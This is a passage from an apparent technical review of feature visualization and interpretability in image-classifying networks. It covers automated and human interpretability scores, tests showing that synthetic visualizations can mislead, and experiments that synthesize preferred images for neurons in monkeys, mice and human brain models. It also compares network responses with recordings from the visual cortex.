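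The program made it possible to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Some networks have a group of units that score only slightly above 0.5, and these units seem to account for much of the variation, so a low average doesn't mean that all of a network's units are hard to understand. Units in wider layers tended to score higher. Sparse autoencoders did not systematically improve scores in a first exploratory test.

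The program has no information about what causes a unit's response. It gives a high score whenever the images with the strongest responses look alike and differ from those with the weakest, even if people would misjudge which shared feature excites the unit. Its scores closely match human scores, which suggests that people may also solve the task largely by comparing the overall look of the images. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A high score also doesn't show that the network needs the unit. Researchers test that by disabling it (ablation).

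Scores also changed during training. In a ResNet-50 trained for 100 rounds, the average rose to about 0.93 after the first round, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a lower score can mean that a unit detects something harder to recognize from a few pictures, rather than several unrelated things.

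Other automatic measures also depend on how similar the images that activate a unit most strongly are. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) judges the features of sparse autoencoders with the Monosemanticity Score, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts the examples into numerical descriptions of their meaning, then measures how clear their common theme is, whether they contain several distinct themes, and how much different units overlap. User studies compared these measures with human judgement, but the studies show only that the measures reflect what people see in the examples.

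### Comparing responses inside the network

Experiments with people can't distinguish a misleading picture from a good one that is hard to understand. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore compared synthetic images and photographs inside the network. They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its responses to ordinary photographs stay almost the same. They then asked whether synthetic images and photographs also activate different units in unaltered networks.

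If a synthetic image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1 with ten categories and ten synthetic images for each. In each layer, they ranked the activations produced by an image from lowest to highest and calculated how well the rankings of two images agreed. They did this for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same category, two photographs of different categories, and a photograph with a synthetic image of its category. The agreement for the last kind of pair can then be placed on a scale:

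similarity = (r_synthetic − r_different) ÷ (r_same − r_different)

A value of 1 means the synthetic image resembles a photograph of a cat as much as another cat photograph does, and 0 means it resembles the cat photograph no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. If the three correlations in a layer were 0.12 for the synthetic image, 0.10 for different categories and 0.30 for the same category, the similarity would be (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

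The similarity was close to zero in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Differences in early layers may be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in edges and colours. But the similarity was also low in middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units for patterns and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

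Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail this check, using photographs from two other collections, one of which contained only objects outside ImageNet's categories. In most layers, two photographs of the same category from these collections were much more alike than an ImageNet photograph and a synthetic image. Ordinary differences between collections therefore don't explain the result, though synthetic images may fail because they are far more unusual than any of these photographs.

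Differences in layout may explain part of the gap. The comparison treats a channel's activation at each position as a separate value, so two images with the same features in different places can appear dissimilar. Photographs often have their main object near the centre, while synthetic images tend to scatter fragments over the whole picture. The experiment also tested only the output units of one network, with one way of making the images. VITAL might do better because it copies the range of activations that photographs produce.

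Passing the check would not prove that a picture is right. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a collection of photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass because it would activate the same units as the photographs do, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow. A unit's top dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs themselves.

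### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a viewer could learn from a perfect visualization. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns every image an activation between 0 and 1. The visualization shows the viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. The viewer must then predict f(x) for another image x.

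One safe strategy is always to guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, which can never be wrong by more than half the range. Their first theorem shows that without further knowledge no strategy can guarantee anything better. For any strategy and any unit, there is another possible unit f′ with the same visualization for which

largest error over all images ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

Suppose two units respond to a dog's face, and let x be the visible share of the face, from 0 to 1. The first unit responds only when more than half the face is visible, with f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1). The second responds fully once half the face is visible, with f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

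| Visible share of the face | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the first unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of the second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A whole face gives both units their highest activation and an empty picture gives both their lowest, so a visualization can return the same two pictures for both. But half a face gives one unit an activation of 0 and the other 1, so any single guess for half a face is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't even be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. In this example, the activation for half a face is closer to the minimum for one unit and closer to the maximum for the other.

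Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help, even if training has minimized the network's average error, because a small network can calculate either function. What can help is knowing more about the shape of the function:

| What the viewer knows about the function | What the visualization guarantees |
|---|---|
| It always rises, or always falls, as the inputs increase | No better than the midpoint |
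| It consists of straight pieces | No better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | The largest error may still be a quarter of the range |
| It can't be steeper than a known limit | Useful only if the limit is low |
| It is a straight line with one input | An exact prediction |
| It is constant | An exact prediction |

In the example with the dog's face, both functions have a slope of 2 where they rise. If the viewer knew that the slope never exceeds 1, the only possible function would be the straight line f(x) = x, and half a face would have to produce a response of 0.5.

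When a function has more than one input, knowing where it reaches its minimum and maximum may not be enough to identify it, even if it is linear. Consider two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the functions f₁ = x₁, which ignores the second pixel, and f₂ = 1 − x₂, which ignores the first. Both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0.

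The theorems also apply to top dataset examples, because two simple functions can share their five or ten strongest images and still differ on images close to those. They are compatible with the experiments on people, because viewers' guesses may be right for the units that training produces, even though they would be wrong for other units with the same visualizations. The theorems concern the worst possible function and the image with the largest error, so a viewer who is right about nearly every photograph would still fail by their standard. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. How often training produces such functions is unknown, but the sharp fall in accuracy at the 99th percentile suggests that viewers often guess wrong even about ordinary networks.

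### Hypotheses and simpler functions

Geirhos and colleagues still regard visualizations as useful for exploring a network. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence, such as real images. The captioning network described earlier illustrates this approach. The synthetic images for "A bird is sitting on a branch" contained no birds, which suggested a fault, and researchers confirmed it by removing the bird from a real photograph.

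Such cases show that a synthetic image can lead to a correct hypothesis, and Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images are more informative than no images. Neither finding shows that people form better hypotheses from synthetic images than from photographs. The advice to combine the two kinds of image also has little experimental support so far. In the test with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues gave one group five photographs and four synthetic images for each unit, and this group did no better than people who saw only one kind.

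Part of the case for visualization is mathematical, but it applies only to restricted classes of function. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty or constraint on the image can remove the ambiguity of linear functions. Suppose the earlier unit, with weights 3 and 4, could also output negative sums. Among inputs of length 1, its highest activation is 5, at (0.6, 0.8), and its lowest is −5, at the opposite point. Half the difference between these activations is 5, and multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 5 gives the weights (3, 4). The two activations average zero, so the unit adds no constant, and the viewer can predict its response to any input.

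Units in deep networks are not linear, but some may be closer to linear than others. Geirhos and colleagues took 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had scores of how well people predicted the responses, and ran activation maximization from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most. A linear unit's gradient would point in the same direction at every step. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search were easier for people to predict; the correlation between the angle and the human score was −0.36. The relation weakened when the researchers included later steps, and a second measure of linearity, based on how far the whole search deviated from a straight line, had no significant relation to the scores.

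The slope limit in the theorems suggests that visualizations should be more reliable for networks that resist adversarial examples, because their activations tend to change more slowly as the image changes. The better results with synthetic images for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fit this prediction, but they come from a single network, and photographs were still more useful for predicting its units' responses.

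## Synthetic preferred images tested on living neurons

Gradient ascent works on an artificial unit because the researcher knows every weight between the pixels and the unit. Nobody knows the corresponding connection strengths for a brain cell, so researchers cannot calculate its gradient. They could estimate it by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the firing changes, but a colour picture 256 pixels high and wide has 196,608 such values. At four pictures a second, one step of gradient ascent would take almost 14 hours, even if the cell always responded the same way to the same picture.

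Neuroscientists have got round this either by searching without a gradient, keeping and recombining the images that excite the cell most, or by fitting an artificial network to the cell's responses and using the network's gradient. With either method, they can then show the image to the animal and measure how strongly the cell responds.

### Breeding images from a cell's responses

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched without a gradient. Other researchers had already bred stimuli for brain cells, but from shapes defined by properties such as curvature and orientation. Ponce and colleagues instead bred codes of 4,096 numbers for a generator like the one that Nguyen and colleagues had used with artificial units. Their method, XDREAM, works as follows:

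1. Make 40 images, starting from random grey textures.
2. Show each one to a monkey for a tenth of a second while it looks at a fixed point. Count the cell's impulses from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears, and subtract the background rate.
3. Keep the codes of the ten images with the highest counts.
4. Make 30 new codes by mixing numbers from successful codes and changing some of them at random.
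5. Turn the 40 codes into images and repeat, for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

Suppose a code had only three numbers, and (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) both produced images that excited the neuron. A new code might take its middle number from the second code and the others from the first, giving (2, 3, 1), and a random change might turn this into (2, 3, 1.4). Most changes don't help, but the ten best codes go into the next round unchanged. This also lets the experimenter remeasure any image that scored well by luck.

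Ponce and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys. Earlier studies had found cells that respond to hands and faces in this late stage of the visual system. Some electrodes picked up one cell and others several neighbouring cells, so researchers refer to recording sites rather than cells. In 45 of 46 experiments, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly, with average increases of 25 to 84 impulses a second, depending on the animal. The team also mixed in a fixed set of reference pictures, and the responses to these stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the sites had not simply become more excitable.

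The synthetic images often excited a site more than any natural picture in the test. The strongest responses to the two kinds of image differed significantly in 25 of 46 experiments, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. The other 21 experiments showed no significant difference. These comparisons used at most a few thousand natural pictures, so a more effective photograph may well exist for some sites.

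For one cell, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape with a smaller, pinkish round area on top that had dark spots. Ponce and colleagues ran the search three times on different days, and the results were similar but not identical. When they showed the cell 2,550 natural pictures, five of the ten that excited it most contained a monkey's head and torso. Another site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown, whom the monkey saw every day, than to its best synthetic image. The synthetic images for this site still somewhat resembled the worker.

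Repeated searches help separate what a site responds to from what the generator adds. Each half of the brain mainly receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, and the shapes that recurred across searches appeared in the corresponding half of the picture. The generator had to fill the other half too, but a viewer can learn little about the site from it.

Ponce and colleagues also tested XDREAM in the primary visual cortex (V1), where they knew roughly what to expect. They recorded from a seventh monkey and measured which angles of stripes excited each site. The angles in the centre of the synthetic images matched these preferences fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

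They then tested whether the synthetic image predicts responses to photographs not used in the search. For several sites in three monkeys, they used the internal activations of an image classifier to pick the ten photographs most similar to the synthetic image, ten of intermediate similarity and the ten least similar. The most similar photographs excited the sites most, although less than the synthetic images did. This is some evidence that a preferred stimulus helps predict more than a site's peak response, but sorting photographs into three broad groups is much easier than predicting the response to each one.

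How invariant a cell appeared also depended on the images used to test it. When Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated natural pictures, cells mostly kept the same order of preference among them, but the order was less stable for the synthetic images. An experimenter who tests a cell only with moderately exciting pictures may therefore overestimate how much variation the cell tolerates.

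### How often the search succeeds

In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran 252 such experiments on two more monkeys, with a different rule for choosing new codes. They compared three stages of the visual system: the border between V1 and the next area, V2; a middle area, V4; and the inferior temporal cortex. Each entry in the table gives the results for the two monkeys.

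| Area | Final images beat the first ones | Final images beat the reference pictures | Rounds to reach half the maximum response |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 97% and 91% | 97% and 89% | 10.5 and 12.0 |
| V4 | 86% and 93% | 79% and 67% | 13.7 and 14.6 |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 71% and 83% | 61% and 55% | 17.5 and 16.4 |

The reference pictures were hard to beat because Rose and colleagues had picked ones that already excited the site strongly. The search was slower and less reliable at later stages of visual processing, probably because cells there respond to more specific combinations of features, which are harder to find by chance.

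Experiments on artificial units suggest that a search of this length often stops short of the best image. In *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) treated units in image classifiers as cells with unknown weights. For one output unit, the most exciting of 1.4 million photographs gave an activation of 40.6, while the search reached 72.4 after 10,000 presentations. The search beat every photograph for the vast majority of units. But when it started from photographs that already excited a unit strongly, the final activation was somewhat higher in later layers, though not in an early one, so searches from random codes had missed the highest peak for many later units. If cells in the inferior temporal cortex are similar, their evolved images are very strong stimuli but not necessarily the strongest.

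### Using a fitted network to find the image

An encoding model is a network fitted to predict the responses of brain cells or regions to images. Once researchers have one, they can run ordinary gradient ascent on a cell's predicted response. The resulting image is the cell's most exciting input, or MEI. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models*, developed a procedure for testing MEIs on the cells themselves:

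1. On the first day, show a mouse thousands of photographs and record from more than 2,000 cells in V1 at once, using a microscope that detects activity as changes in fluorescence.
2. Overnight, train a network to predict every cell's response to each photograph.
3. Choose 150 cells and compute an MEI for each by gradient ascent, starting from a random image.
4. Over the next days, find the same cells again under the microscope, show the mouse the MEIs and compare the responses with those to other images.

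All the cells in the model share three convolutional layers, and each has its own weights for combining the features that these layers compute. If F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on are the shared features of image x, then

predicted response = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …

Because the cells share features, the network can learn these from thousands of cells together and has to learn only a set of weights for each cell. The model also corrects for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running, which affect the responses but which the experimenters couldn't control.

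Many of the MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, unlike the textbook description of what V1 cells prefer. Since Hubel and Wiesel, neuroscientists have usually described a V1 cell's preferred stimulus as a Gabor patch, a few soft parallel stripes that fade out at the edges. Walker and colleagues tested whether the details in the MEIs mattered by giving the MEIs the same average brightness and contrast, then comparing each with several alternatives. These included the linear receptive field (the best image according to a model without the intermediate nonlinear steps), the best Gabor patch according to the full model, and the best of 5,000 new photographs, both cropped to match the MEI and in full.

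| Comparison image | Cells tested | Stronger average response to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the comparison image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best cropped photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The first row combines five mice, and the others come from a single mouse. The advantage over Gabor patches is clear, so the odd corners and checkerboards are not just a product of the fitted network. The advantage over photographs is smaller and was not significant for most cells. Walker and colleagues chose cells with reliable responses that the models predicted reasonably well, so the success rate for all V1 cells may be lower.

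Recorded responses from living neurons are a stronger test than a visualization of an artificial unit. An artificial unit's high activation is expected, because the search calculates the activation at every step and stops when it is high. An encoding model of a neuron has learned from only a few thousand photographs, so gradient ascent could easily find a fooling image, for which the model predicts a strong response but the cell stays silent. If the cell does respond strongly, it is no longer plausible that the image only fools the model. The predicted and measured responses to the MEIs had an average correlation of 0.68, and the images consistently excited the cells they were made for more than other cells.

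An MEI can excite a cell strongly and still be a poor guide to the cell's responses to other images. Walker and colleagues used each MEI as a template, multiplying it with an image pixel by pixel and adding up the results, as the line detector does with its weights. They did the same with the linear receptive fields, which predicted the cells' responses better even though the MEIs excited the cells more. This can happen when a cell combines its inputs nonlinearly.

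XDREAM measures the cell's response in every round, so errors in a model of the cell can't affect the search. Ponce and colleagues report that its images could excite cells more than images optimized with fitted networks. But each search takes hours of an animal's time and finds images for only one site, or for the average response of a group. With an encoding model, one recording session provides MEIs for many cells, and researchers can run as many further searches on the model as they want.

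### Exciting some cells and not others

Exciting a cell strongly is easier than exciting it without exciting its neighbours, because nearby cells often respond to the same part of the picture. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, attempted both in area V4 of monkeys. They used a deep network as a model of the visual system to synthesize images intended to produce chosen patterns of activity. Some images raised the firing at a target site above the level that natural images produced. Others changed the activity of a whole population of sites in a chosen way and controlled individual sites more independently than earlier methods had, although the researchers describe this control as imperfect.

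Controlling a population tests more of the model than a single MEI does. To raise activity at one site and keep it low at the others, the model must correctly predict how the sites' responses differ, including which features fail to excite the neighbours. A model that had learned only that all the sites respond to strong contrast could still produce an image that excites the target site, but the image would excite the other sites too.

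The method can also start from a natural image. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a model to design changes to natural images and tested the altered images on populations of cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. They aimed to change the activity of target cells deep in the brain, which usually requires an invasive technique.

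### Searching for what a cell ignores

To find out which parts of an MEI could change without reducing the response, Ding and colleagues synthesized 20 further images for each cell in mouse V1. Starting from the MEI, they made the images differ from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while keeping the predicted response to each one high:

predicted response to each image ≥ 0.85 × predicted response to the MEI

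The resulting images are called varied exciting inputs. Features that stay the same in all 20 images are probably ones the cell requires, while the cell tolerates changes in the features that vary. The method correctly identified these properties in simulated simple and complex cells.

Some real cells resembled one of these two types. Others responded to many different crops of the same texture. Many had a mixture that researchers hadn't described before, which Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance. Such a cell responds best when one part of its receptive field contains a fixed pattern and the other contains almost any crop of a preferred texture. The texture part also tends to prefer finer detail. Ding and colleagues suggest that these cells help detect object boundaries, where a fine texture often meets a smoother surface, but they did not test whether the mouse uses them this way.

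In tests by Ding and colleagues on eight mice, 500 cells responded to the varied images on average 75 percent as strongly as to the MEI. The model had predicted at least 85 percent. In a further test on 149 cells, with 20 presentations of each image, 18 percent of the images produced responses significantly below the 85 percent level. Some of the other 82 percent may also have fallen short, since a small shortfall is hard to detect in noisy responses. Ding and colleagues estimate that individual images typically produced 64 to 73 percent of the MEI response.

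Images that were as far from the MEI as the varied images, but in random directions, excited the cells much less, as did similar natural images. The cells therefore did not keep responding strongly to just any change of that size. A simple classifier could also use the activity of many V1 cells to identify which of two varied images the mouse was looking at in a median of 80 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A change that barely affects one cell's response may therefore still be visible to the animal.

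Ding and colleagues also applied the method to the mouse in which other researchers had reconstructed half a billion synapses. Cells that received signals tended to be more invariant than the cells that sent them. This fits Hubel's proposal about the wiring of complex cells, and adds evidence from actual connections, seen with electron microscopy. Each cell's invariance, however, was estimated from a model of its responses.

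### When the best change depends on the starting picture

Results from the retina show a more basic problem with describing a cell by one preferred image. Ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, are traditionally labeled ON if they respond when their part of the image gets brighter and OFF if they respond when it gets darker. Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, found that whether a cell acts as ON or OFF can depend on the image it is shown.

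They showed natural images to retinas from mice and axolotls (a kind of salamander) and added faint random checkerboards to the images. For each image, they averaged the checkerboards, giving more weight to those that produced more impulses:

local preference = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here p is a checkerboard and n is the number of impulses that followed it. Suppose adding 1 to the brightness of a spot leads to 8 impulses, and subtracting 1 leads to 4. The result for that spot is (8 − 4)/12, or about 0.33, so brightening it excites the cell. If the same changes to another photograph produced 4 and 8 impulses, the result would be −0.33, and darkening the spot would excite the cell. The average is an experimental estimate of the gradient at each photograph. It is practical to measure because each checkerboard changes many points at once.

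About 14 percent of the mouse cells and 17 percent of the axolotl cells reversed in this way between images. The location of the most effective change also moved for some cells. A linear model can't explain either result, since its gradient is the same for every image. A small convolutional network predicted the local preferences much better, although Goldin and colleagues had trained it only on images without checkerboards.

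The network also suggested a cause. The cells that reversed seemed to combine signals from two pathways, one that responds to light and another that responds to dark. If d is the difference between a spot's brightness and mid-grey, a simple version of such a cell is

response = max(0, d) + max(0, −d)

Brightening the spot raises the response when the spot is lighter than grey, and darkening it raises the response when it is darker than grey. The cell measures contrast and has two preferred stimuli, one very light and one very dark. A search that starts on one side of grey would find only one of them. Goldin and colleagues tested this explanation with a drug that blocks the pathway for light. In cells that had reversed, the preference for brightening remained in only 4 percent of cases under the drug, while the preference for darkening hardly changed.

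Most of the cells did not reverse, so the traditional labels remain useful for them. But for a cell that does, an experimenter can't even predict from its preferred image whether brightening an ordinary photograph will raise or lower its firing.

### Images for models of human brain regions

Researchers can rarely place electrodes in a healthy person's brain, so studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, called voxels, each containing very many cells. A preferred image synthesized from fMRI data therefore shows what excites a region or a voxel, which may differ from what excites any single cell inside it.

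In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks from scratch to predict brain scan measurements in four regions that earlier work had linked to faces, bodies, words and places. The networks learned from scans of four people looking at photographs of everyday scenes, without any labels for what the photographs contained. The researchers then compared the model with real brains on 1,000 photographs held back from training. For the typical voxel, the predictions reached about 65 percent of the accuracy that noise in the measurements allows.

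Khosla and Wehbe then examined the networks with feature visualization and with the overlap method of Bau and colleagues. The best-matching concepts were "head" for the face region, "person" for the body region and "signboard" for the word region. These labels describe the networks' responses to separate images that the four people had not seen during the experiment. There is good reason to trust the labels because they agree with decades of brain experiments, but a surprising label would need to be confirmed with a new scan.

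When they retrained the networks without any images from a region's preferred category, such as faces, most of the selectivity for that category remained. From this they infer their main conclusion, that these regions respond to general visual patterns that faces share with other things, and do not contain machinery that works only for faces. The same distinction matters here, because the experiment removed faces only from the networks' training. The remaining scans still came from people who had seen faces all their lives, and this experience may have shaped how their brains responded to everything else.

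Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied a much larger encoding model. TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain, using the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer trained on video. Bladon and Bent built images by adjusting waves, as in the Fourier method, with the goal

average prediction in the target region − average prediction everywhere else − a small penalty on strong waves

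Without the second term, the search tended to find images that excited many regions at once. The search used no generator, so a generator could not have been the source of a face in the image.

Bladon and Bent chose seven regions and ran five searches for each. The patterns grew larger and more organized from V1 to V4, as a neuroscientist would expect. The images for the face region contained eyes, noses and mouths, while those for a region that responds to moving things had sharp streaks, like a long-exposure photograph. The images for a region linked to places contained only parallel lines, which they did not interpret further. The regions were not perfectly separate, since the image for V3 had a higher predicted response in V4 than in V3. In the figure showing the searches, they replaced one of the face images with the clearest face their method had produced, so the figure may make the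 method look more reliable than it is.

The model predicted an activation of 0.34 in the face region for the best synthetic face image, about four times the 0.08 it predicted for a photograph of a face. Nobody in the study viewed these images in a scanner, so the predictions were not tested. The ratio also depends on where the scale has its zero, and it falls to about 3.6 if activations are measured from the value for random noise, about −0.02. The comparison used a single portrait, converted to grey and repeated as a motionless video, and another portrait might have scored higher.

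Bladon and Bent regard the image as an adversarial "super-stimulus", not an ideal face. It shows what the model has learned to associate with the face region, but the result could come from a real preference in the brain or from a weakness in the model. Scanning people's brains while they view the image and the photograph would help to distinguish these explanations. If the photograph produced the stronger response, the search would have found an image that fools TRIBE v2.

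## How closely artificial neurons resemble cells in the visual system

Networks that learned only from photographs can predict fairly well how cells in a monkey's visual system will respond to new pictures. Engineers based some features of these networks on the visual system, so part of the resemblance was built in. The similarities that appeared during training are more informative because engineers didn't design them.

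### Copied features and learned features

*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) describes how modellers extended Hubel and Wiesel's account by assuming that each visual area repeats the step from simple to complex responses. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima used this plan to build the Neocognitron, a network that alternates layers that detect features with layers that tolerate small shifts in position. Yann LeCun and colleagues kept much of this layout in their 1989 convolutional network and trained its weights with gradients.

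A convolutional network starts training with random weights, so its first layer contains no edge detectors. After training on photographs, this layer usually has detectors for edges at many angles and for contrasts between colours. Klindt and colleagues list both among the detectors that image networks share with the visual cortex, along with curve detectors and centre-surround detectors, which respond to a spot that contrasts with its surroundings.

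| Similarity to the visual system | Source in a convolutional network |
|---|---|
| Receptive fields are small at first and grow from layer to layer | Design |
| The same kind of detector exists at many positions | Design |
| Later responses tolerate small shifts in position | Mostly design (pooling) |
| Early units detect edges and colour contrasts | Training |
| Later units respond to textures, parts and objects | Training |

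Edge detectors alone are weak evidence that a network works like a brain, because very different kinds of training produce them. In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) trained networks to remove noise from small unlabelled photographs, and the networks developed both edge detectors and centre-surround detectors. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a network that learned to predict its next input from recent ones and developed units like simple and complex cells, in a mixture similar to that in the first two visual areas of macaques. Natural scenes are full of edges, so a system that learns from them may well develop edge detectors whatever its task.

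Edge detection is also an incomplete description of the primary visual cortex (V1). *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* points out that many V1 cells are neither simple nor complex, and that the classical models often fail to predict these cells' responses to natural images. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) predicted V1 responses better with deep networks. A comparison based only on edge detectors would miss whatever improved these predictions.

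### Predicting a cell's response from units

To measure the resemblance, researchers usually test how well a network's activations predict recorded responses:

1. Show the same images to an animal and to the network, and record the responses of both.
2. For each recorded cell or site, use some of the images to find the weighted combination of units in one layer that best reproduces its responses.
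3. Use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Divide by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows, called the noise ceiling.

The weighted combination has the same form as in Walker and colleagues' models of mouse cells, but here the network has usually learned a task such as classifying objects, and only the final weights are fitted to the recordings.

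Brain-Score, a public ranking of models introduced in 2018, includes many tests of this kind. It also scores how closely a model's behaviour matches that of people and monkeys, as *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) explains. One test uses the responses of 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex to 3,200 images. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, give its formula, which splits the images in ten different ways:

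score = average over the ten splits of (median correlation across sites) ÷ noise ceiling

The ceiling for these recordings is 0.82, so an average median correlation of 0.5 would give a score of 0.5/0.82, or about 0.61. Some studies instead report the share of variance explained, which is the square of a correlation. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 49 percent of the variance, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

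A high score means that a weighted sum of the layer's units can predict the cell's response, even if no single unit responds like the cell. For example, ten units that each detect vertical edges of one colour could together predict the response of a cell that responds to vertical edges of every colour. A visualization of one unit's preferred stimulus may therefore look nothing like the preferred stimulus of any cell that the layer predicts well.

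Representational similarity analysis avoids fitting these weights. For every pair of images, researchers calculate how differently a layer responds to the two images, do the same for a brain area, and correlate the two sets of differences. The correlation is high if, for example, the layer and the brain area both respond similarly to two dogs and very differently to a dog and a car.

### The first strong result

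In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex and 128 in V4 of two monkeys as the animals viewed 5,760 images. The images showed objects from eight categories in varying positions, sizes and poses, on unrelated backgrounds.

The researchers first tested thousands of small convolutional networks with different designs. Networks that were better at categorizing the objects also tended to be better at predicting recordings from the inferior temporal cortex. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among designs selected for categorization accuracy. The best designs selected for accuracy predicted the recordings as well as designs selected for predicting them.

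Yamins and colleagues then used pictures of other objects to develop a more accurate network with four layers. Its last layer explained 48.5 percent of the variance not due to noise in the responses of the inferior temporal cortex, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. They used the recordings only to fit the final weighted sums, so the other similarities must have come from the network's design and the object task.

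They also tested whether knowing the categories would be enough to predict the neurons' responses. A hypothetical model with perfect access to every category label predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex significantly less well than the network did. It explained almost none of the variance in V4, while the network's third layer explained 51.7 percent. Optimizing the network for the object task had therefore also made a middle layer resemble a middle stage of the visual system. The network left about half of the variance in each area unexplained.

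### Layers and brain areas

The match between V4 and a middle layer suggested that a network's layers might correspond to the visual areas in order. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) summarizes a 2015 human brain-scanning study by Güçlü and van Gerven that supported this. Early layers matched V1 to V3, and deeper layers matched V4 and a region further along that responds to objects.

The correspondence between network layers and visual areas depends on what the network has learned as well as on the order of its layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many different tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the one that best predicted V1. In an untrained network of the same design, and in networks trained on some simple tasks such as finding edges, the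 same layer was best for both.

In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network needs a hierarchy, in which each area builds on the one before, to predict activity in the visual areas accurately. They trained networks directly on human brain scans. One network predicted activity in V1 to V4 together, and another had a separate branch for each area. The separate branches predicted activity accurately without developing a hierarchy of features.

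Brain-Score doesn't test the order either, since it uses only the best-matching layer for each area. A network could score well even if its best layer for V4 came before its best layer for V1.

### Better classifiers and untrained networks

The link between accuracy and prediction that Yamins and colleagues found does not hold in newer networks. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined the models on Brain-Score. The best predictions of responses in the inferior temporal cortex improved until classifiers reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse as accuracy rose further. At their peak, the predictions explained roughly half the variance in the responses. Hundreds of publicly available networks showed a similar reversal on a second set of monkey recordings. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that surpasses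 people on ImageNet, predicted the cells' responses only about as well as a small network from 2019.

These networks differed in many ways besides accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and found a plateau rather than a decline. They fitted curves to the scores, with C for the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations:

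match with brain recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

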